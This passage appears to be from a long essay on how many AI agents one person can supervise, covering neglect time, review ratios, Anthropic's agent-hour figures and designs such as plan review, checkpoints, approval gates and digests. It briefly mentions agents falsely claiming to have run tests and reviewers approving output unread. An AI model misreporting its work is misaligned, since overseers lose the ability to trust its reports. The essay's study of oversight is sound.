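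A cautious user who returns every five minutes to an agent that could work alone for 20 will run only two agents instead of five. This wastes time but does little harm. Overestimating neglect time is more dangerous. If the billing agent leaves out the refunds in its third minute, its real neglect time is three minutes, even if the user believes it is 20. With five-minute interactions, the formula then gives a fan-out of 1.6, too low for even a second agent. The user sees no sign of this and continues to run five.

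Neglect time also depends on what the user will accept. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect tolerance, or how well a robot copes without attention, to work out how many robots a person can manage. Someone with lower standards can leave each agent alone for longer, so the formula will give that person a higher fan-out even though the agents are no better.

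Robot studies often assume that the machines work on independent tasks, but the agents' tasks in the billing project depend on each other. If the invoice agent and the report agent both use the faulty balance function, one mistake affects three sets of results. The user has three chances to notice it, but may also take the agreement among the results as a sign that the balance is right.

### Longer runs and the time to review them

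At first sight, longer runs should let people supervise more agents. With interactions still at five minutes, an agent that works alone for an hour gives a fan-out of 13. But an hour of work usually takes longer to check than 20 minutes of it. If each minute of agent work needs r minutes of review, then IT = r × NT, and the run length cancels out:

FO = 1/r + 1

At five minutes of review for every 20 minutes of work, r is 0.25 and the fan-out is five for a run of any length. The alternative is to keep each review at five minutes however long the run was:

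| Length of run | Proportional review | Fan-out | Fan-out with five-minute reviews | Review per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 5 | 13 | 5 minutes |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 5 | 97 | 38 seconds |

The last column applies to the five-minute reviews. A person who supervises 97 overnight runs this way is hardly supervising them at all.

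Longer runs save some effort because the user has to recover the context less often. If recovering context takes two of the original five minutes and only the other three grow with the run, fan-out rises from 5 to about 6.5 for one-hour runs and 7.5 for eight-hour runs, and it cannot exceed 7.7 however long the runs are.

Larger gains have to come from spending less time on each unit of work. A user can do that by checking less or by using a tool that makes the same check faster. Halving the review time in the example would raise fan-out from five to nine. When a long run ends in a small change, r is low even if the user checks the change carefully.

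Faster agents lower fan-out. If the agent does its 20 minutes of work in 10, and the result still takes 5 minutes to review, fan-out falls from five to three. The user still handles as many results, but with fewer agents. A person may be able to keep ten agents busy only because the agents are slow.

Much of the slowness can come from outside the model. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents, directed by another Claude session, built 11 features of a phone app one after another. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to software builds, tests, checks in a phone simulator and gaps between messages. A person supervising such an agent would be free during the tests, so test time counts towards neglect time. Faster tests would finish the work sooner and lower the fan-out. The timings are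 approximate because an AI agent classified them, with an error it estimated at about 10%.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

The most detailed figures on parallel work inside one company come from Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents, meaning those in sessions an employee started and directed, worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

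The ratio doesn't mean that each employee directs six agents at once. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. They also counted the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task, so an agent with several helpers can log many hours while the employee follows a single conversation. Agents can also work at night, when nobody is directing them.

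Even so, the ratio limits how much attention employees can give to agents' work. An employee who did nothing but supervise could spend at most ten minutes on each hour of agent work. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a ratio of 19 to one for the company's research organisations, where the maximum is just over three minutes. People who work more than 40 hours a week have a little more time, but they also have other things to do.

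An hour of agent work may not produce an hour's worth of results to check. For example, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) excludes abandoned tasks, trivial bugs the agent had introduced itself, and needlessly long planning documents from its estimate of how long the work in a set of transcripts would have taken people.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports weekly figures of 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of the output.

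The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token (the unit in which a model produces text) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. That speed suits prose, but for code with ten words to a line it equals 1,500 lines an hour, three times the maximum that the older study of code review recommended. On the other hand, the total includes commands and drafts that the agent later replaced, and much of it may not need a reader. The figures are strong evidence that engineers leave most of the output unread, but they don't show whether the tenth that engineers read was the tenth that most needed review.

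Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, which includes writing instructions for agents, reviewing plans meant for other agents and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work grew from 10% of the average employee's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026). *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions, which can last a minute or a day. An automatic classifier also judged each session in a sample of 2,000 from only a one-line summary.

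Not all meta-work is supervision. Someone who documents a team's procedures for agents is preparing future work and may never look at a result. Still, the employees seem to feel that their jobs have changed. In an April survey, 20% of the answers to an open question described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes". Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that this does not necessarily represent 20% of the staff.

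An engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents give no sense of priority, comparing them to children who report an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. The user may spend five minutes on a question about formatting while another agent waits to ask whether it should delete a table of customer records. The queue model above omits this problem because it treats every result as equally urgent, so the order doesn't matter. IBM researchers who interviewed developers describe a related strain as "vibing fatigue". Fortin, whose article advertises a tool for handling agents' requests, says they attribute it partly to permission requests and switching between tasks.

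Anthropic is a poor guide to ordinary workplaces because it makes the agents, its staff tripled in a year, and one employee spoke of "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Outsiders can't reproduce the results, because the company published totals and charts without the underlying data. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, since Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. A large ratio of agent hours to human hours is good publicity for a company that sells agents. The findings about unread output and waiting are less flattering, so they are less likely to be exaggerated.

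### What idle time shows about supervision

Agents in Anthropic's interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

Elapsed time can include hours when nobody was at work. If an agent works from five to six in the evening and the employee replies at nine the next morning, the agent is idle for 15 of 16 hours, or 94% of the session. A few sessions like this would raise the average a lot. The count of agent hours excludes waits longer than 30 minutes, and applying the same rule to the idle share could change it considerably.

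An agent can be idle 80% of the time even when its user runs only that agent, never leaves the desk and checks every turn. This happens if the agent works for 45 seconds, as in a typical Claude Code turn, and the user then spends three minutes reading the result, testing it and writing the next instruction. A user whose agent is never idle may be approving everything automatically without reading it.

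Hochstein observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an undetected fault in a billing system, so a company that tried to cut the 80% could easily make supervision worse. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions separately from how much of the research AI performs.

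### Errors as well as output

To find out whether people supervise worse when they run more agents, researchers have to count the mistakes that get through. The Anthropic study offers some evidence on quality. It compared code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the software, and found that engineers removed or reversed agent-written code as often as code they had written by hand. But the comparison doesn't account for how many agents the engineer was running at the time, or count defects that nobody has discovered.

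Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer by having people run three browser tasks at once, but nobody did the same tasks one at a time for comparison. Later participants, who judged finished runs singly, also missed plenty of errors, so running several agents can't be the only reason people miss them. Parasuraman's flight simulation gives a better reason to expect that it contributes, because competing tasks drew people's attention away from the gauges.

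Researchers could test the effect of the number of agents directly by giving the same people one, three and five agents in random order, planting comparable faults in the work, and counting how many they correct. They would also have to fix either the time for each review or the total time. People might supervise five agents as well as one if they had unlimited time for each result, but with an hour in total, they would have an average of 12 minutes for each of five results.

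A measure of supervision should include the number of faults users miss as well as the share they catch. In a hypothetical case, each agent's work contains one fault per round, and a user catches 60% of faults when supervising one agent but 40% when supervising five. The average number missed per round rises from 0.4 to 3, which is seven and a half times as many faults for five times as much work. Even if the user still caught 60% with five agents, an average of two faults would get through each round. A count of finished tasks would show only the fivefold gain in output.

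## Designs that place human attention where it helps

Users have much less attention to give than agents have work to check, so it matters when an agent calls on them. Designers have five main options, which they can combine:

| When the person steps in | What they see | What they decide | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A plan | Whether the agent has understood the task | Minutes before work starts | A plausible plan hides a wrong assumption |
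| At a fixed checkpoint | The work so far | Whether to continue or go back | The review, plus any wait for the user | The check comes before the error, or long after it |
| When the agent is uncertain | A question | What they meant | Seconds if present, hours if asleep | The agent doesn't notice the gap, or asks too late |
| Before an irreversible action | The action and its effects | Whether to allow it | Seconds if present, hours if asleep | A harmful action looks routine |
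| After the run | A digest of the work | Whether to accept, repair or repeat it | None during the run | The digest omits the fault, or the damage has spread |

### Agreeing a plan

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct in the plan, because the agent hasn't built anything on it yet. However, people often skim plans. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to inspect the result or undo it later. One said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

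Even a careful reader can't judge an assumption that the plan leaves out. One interviewee's agent proposed a connection that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki.

Waypoint is a plan viewer that addresses both problems. It labels each assumption with the evidence for it, lists what the agent could not inspect, and ends each phase with criteria for checking the result. Users can comment on a single passage, reject an assumption or add a criterion. In the experiment, 16 developers planned one feature of a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

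| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (average, 1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Participants were more willing to let the agent proceed when they used Waypoint, but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The researchers planted no errors in the plans, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. The review may also have had little to do with the agents' better follow-through, because Waypoint instructs the agent to check its work against each criterion. All 32 results passed the researchers' tests, even though one of them left out the planned web and mobile changes.

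In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as making a payment or planning a trip. When the original plan was flawed, people's trust matched its quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. For good plans, the figure was 75% to 97%.

Letting people edit the plans improved one of the three flawed plans slightly, but made all three good plans worse on average. Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

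In one task the plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It got the right result in 3% to 6% of cases when it carried out the plan alone, and in about 22% when people could correct its actions. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also says that people can't catch a mistake in the details of an action by approving a high-level plan.

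### Checkpoints during the run

A checkpoint can catch an error before later work depends on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually checked the steps one by one from the beginning, corrected the first error, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

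The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for placing checkpoints. Let V(i) be the expected time still needed once the user has confirmed the first i steps. If the next check comes after step j, then, leaving out the time to explain a correction:

V(i) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Qₘ × [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Confirming the work takes c seconds, and P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is correct. Qₘ is the probability that the first error is at step m, in which case the user inspects m − i steps at d seconds each and the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps at r seconds each. The sum covers every m from i + 1 to j. After an error, the calculation continues from the last correct step. Working backwards from the end of the run gives the j that makes V(i) smallest.

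In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. In the model, the shopping agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of its eight steps right, so about 34% of its runs would be free of errors (0.875⁸). Checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

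These savings depend on the user being there. The tasks took about four minutes, so someone who spent nine and a half minutes on email before returning would lose far more time than a checkpoint saves. But on an eight-hour run, an early checkpoint could save hours of work.

The formula also assumes that users find the error when they look, but in the preliminary study they failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. An agent may also not stop at all, because software enforces some checkpoints while others exist only as instructions, according to *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026).

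### Questions from the agent

An agent that asks when it is uncertain can avoid the guesswork of fixed checkpoints, but the timing of its questions matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded, and its figures come from short tasks of 6 to 20 actions.

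| When the agent got the missing information | Solved, goal missing | Solved, data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal helped agents almost as much after 10% of the run as at the start, but no longer helped by 70%. A late answer about the data source may have done harm. Late answers about rules the work had to follow still helped in software tasks. Agents solved 68% of these tasks when they learned the rule after 90% of the run, and 56% when they never learned it.

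If the same proportions held for an eight-hour run, the user would need to be available for questions about the goal during the first 48 minutes. In 300 further sessions where models could decide whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. In an eight-hour run that started at 9:30 p.m., that would be just before 1 a.m. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

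Gulati and colleagues used a simulated user who always gave the right answer immediately, so their results do not show whether real users would find the questions helpful or answer them correctly. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks, notes that agents can waste people's time by repeating themselves, asking for something the instructions already state, or asking many questions for little gain.

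An agent that asks too few questions causes a different problem. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, describes a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the next attempt contains a new misunderstanding. If each run takes several hours, each round could take a night.

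### Irreversible actions

Some actions need a decision even when the agent is certain. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) names money transfers, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. It recommends a defined rule for each, and suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing.

Products already limit what agents can do alone in several ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to the user, who can change its details instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

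People seem to want this division of labour. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were happy to delegate procedural work but wanted to make consequential decisions themselves. The study used web pages designed to manipulate people, and in 14 of 16 tasks participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. However, this was partly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, which was safe but left the work undone.

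An overnight agent can write bills and queue them for the user to send in the morning, instead of waiting for an answer. This works for bills and emails, but not if the rest of the job depends on the outcome of the delayed action.

### Digests of finished runs

A digest tells the user what the agent did, what it assumed and what remains unresolved. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that has carried out a plan or passed a threshold, such as 10 tool calls or five minutes of work, must review its results before reporting them. It then corrects the work, asks the user, or reports a conclusion with its limitations. But an agent that has misunderstood refunds, for example, may find nothing wrong when it reviews its own work.

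The format of the digest affects which errors people can see. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared the chat record of a finished run with a diagram of its workflow. The diagram gave clearer support when the error was visible in the workflow's structure. Not every error is visible there. In one task, for example, the agent had treated a fictional place in a CV as a real European location.

Digests can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned trace display that may have had this effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. This would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have run a test, but not a test that checked the wrong thing.

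### Keeping reviewers alert

None of these designs helps if the person has stopped looking carefully. To keep screeners attentive, airport security systems occasionally insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tell the screener whether they caught it. Mitchell and colleagues propose similarly planting known errors in agents' work. Reviewers who miss them would take a break, hand over to someone else or be retrained.

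They don't report any measured effects of planted faults on people who supervise agents. The closest evidence is the silent-defect experiment, in which participants did better after learning which faults they had missed, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

Planted faults could also provide an estimate of the chance that a look reveals an error, which is the number missing from the earlier model of how often to look. But estimating it for one person takes many planted faults. If someone catches 10 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and planting 20 faults at one a week takes five months. Each fault also takes time to review, and someone has to make sure that a missed one never reaches customers. Reviewers may also learn to spot only the kinds of fault that their employer plants.

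Rotating reviewers should help with fatigue, since Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break. But each new reviewer first has to understand the run, and if that takes ten minutes, it uses a third of a half-hour shift. Rotation therefore works better for separate pieces of work, such as a queue of small changes, than for a long run with a complicated history.

Reviewers can also write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence them. In the billing example, a user who has written down the correct balance after a refund will notice if the agent's balance is wrong. Writing it down takes about a minute and produces a test the agent didn't help write.

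Designs that force people to think can be unpopular. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which the prompts that best reduced overreliance on AI often frustrated people. In the paper's own experiment, 214 people judged AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

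People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Participants rated doing both exercises as most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance either. The paper also reports a statistical model that contradicts the raw results, in which identifying assumptions made people less accurate. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, since the model also reverses which tasks were harder. Until this conflict is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for either exercise.

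### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. They also describe, but do not measure, a possible feedback loop in which developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, and careful supervision will become harder.

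Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are for employers. They say people should regularly do the work without AI, those who approve an agent's work shouldn't benefit from its approval, and employers should stop rewarding sheer output. Software could also detect whether reviewers have begun to approve complicated work faster or stopped asking for evidence. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

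They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but argue that no interface can fully prevent fatigue in a long session or give people expertise they lack.

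The opposing case is that people should leave routine checks to software and make only the consequential decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that could support this by allowing, blocking or altering an agent's actions (for example, by removing private data), or passing them to a person. Software doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the planted commands than its human testers did. If much of people's inattention comes from repetitive approvals, removing those approvals could leave people more alert for the remaining decisions.

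There is little evidence on how well people make those remaining decisions. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 150 times, but a script approved every request for human review. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but the study simulated the approvals at random. Both show that software can pause for approval, but neither tests how well people decide. In Yan's experiment, people still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions even after an AI model had taken over the routine decisions.

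Automated reviewers may also share the agent's mistakes, just as the agent's tests of its own code can. Wang and colleagues add that such tests give the user more to check. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the agent write tests or told it to handle edge cases, without necessarily understanding which risks it had covered.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and clear limits on what agents may do without approval. But they would doubt that people who see only rare, difficult cases can stay skilled enough to judge them.

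Mitchell and colleagues need to show that people who supervise agents for months become worse at finding planted faults than similar people who keep practising the work, and that their proposed remedies restore this ability without taking too much time. Supporters of automated review need to show that it catches faults the agent can't detect, that it passes the right decisions to people, and that people still make those decisions well when they have seen nothing else for months. The fairest test would give both systems the same amount of human time and compare the harm from all the errors that get through.

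### An overnight run with a combined design

Suppose the agent will spend eight hours rebuilding the billing system, starting at 9:30 in the evening. The times below are illustrative, except for the length of the plan review, which is the average with Waypoint.

| When | What the person does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 pm | Writes six test cases with the correct balances, before seeing a plan | 8 |
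| 9:10 pm | Reviews and revises the plan | 18 |
| By 10:15 pm | Answers one question from the agent | 3 |
| 10:15 pm | Tests the new balance function on the six cases | 7 |
| Overnight | Sleeps | 0 |
| 8:00 am | Reads the digest | 10 |
| | Repeats the six tests and checks a sample of invoices | 13 |
| | Reads the code that calculates balances | 15 |
| | Decides which queued bills to send | 6 |
| Total | | 80 |

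Overnight, the agent works on a copy of the system and can't email customers or change live records. A separate automated reviewer tests each new piece against the original requirements and the six cases. If the agent needs a decision, it records the question and moves on to work that doesn't depend on the answer.

If one of the six cases includes a refund, the person will catch the missing refunds at 10:15 p.m. instead of the next morning, so the mistake will have had 45 minutes to spread instead of eight hours.

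The person spends ten minutes on each hour of agent work. At Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to every employee hour, supervision this thorough would take up the whole working day. Most people would have to run fewer agents or check only the most important jobs this thoroughly.

The design would still miss some errors. At 400 lines an hour, the person reads about 100 lines of code in 15 minutes, which is just over 1% of an 8,000-line change. A rounding error in a monthly report would probably get through unless it affected one of the sampled invoices. The agent might also make a choice without recognising it as one, so it would never appear in the digest. And the person might see a wrong balance without realising it was wrong, as happened with five of the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

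Adding more checks helps least with requirements nobody has thought of. Four independent checks that each catch half the faults would let only about 6% through. But suppose 20% of the faults involve something the user never considered, such as a refund in a different currency, and every check misses them because all four rely on the same list of requirements. The share that gets through then rises to 25%. A colleague who didn't help write that list is more likely to notice such a gap than the same user checking a fifth time.
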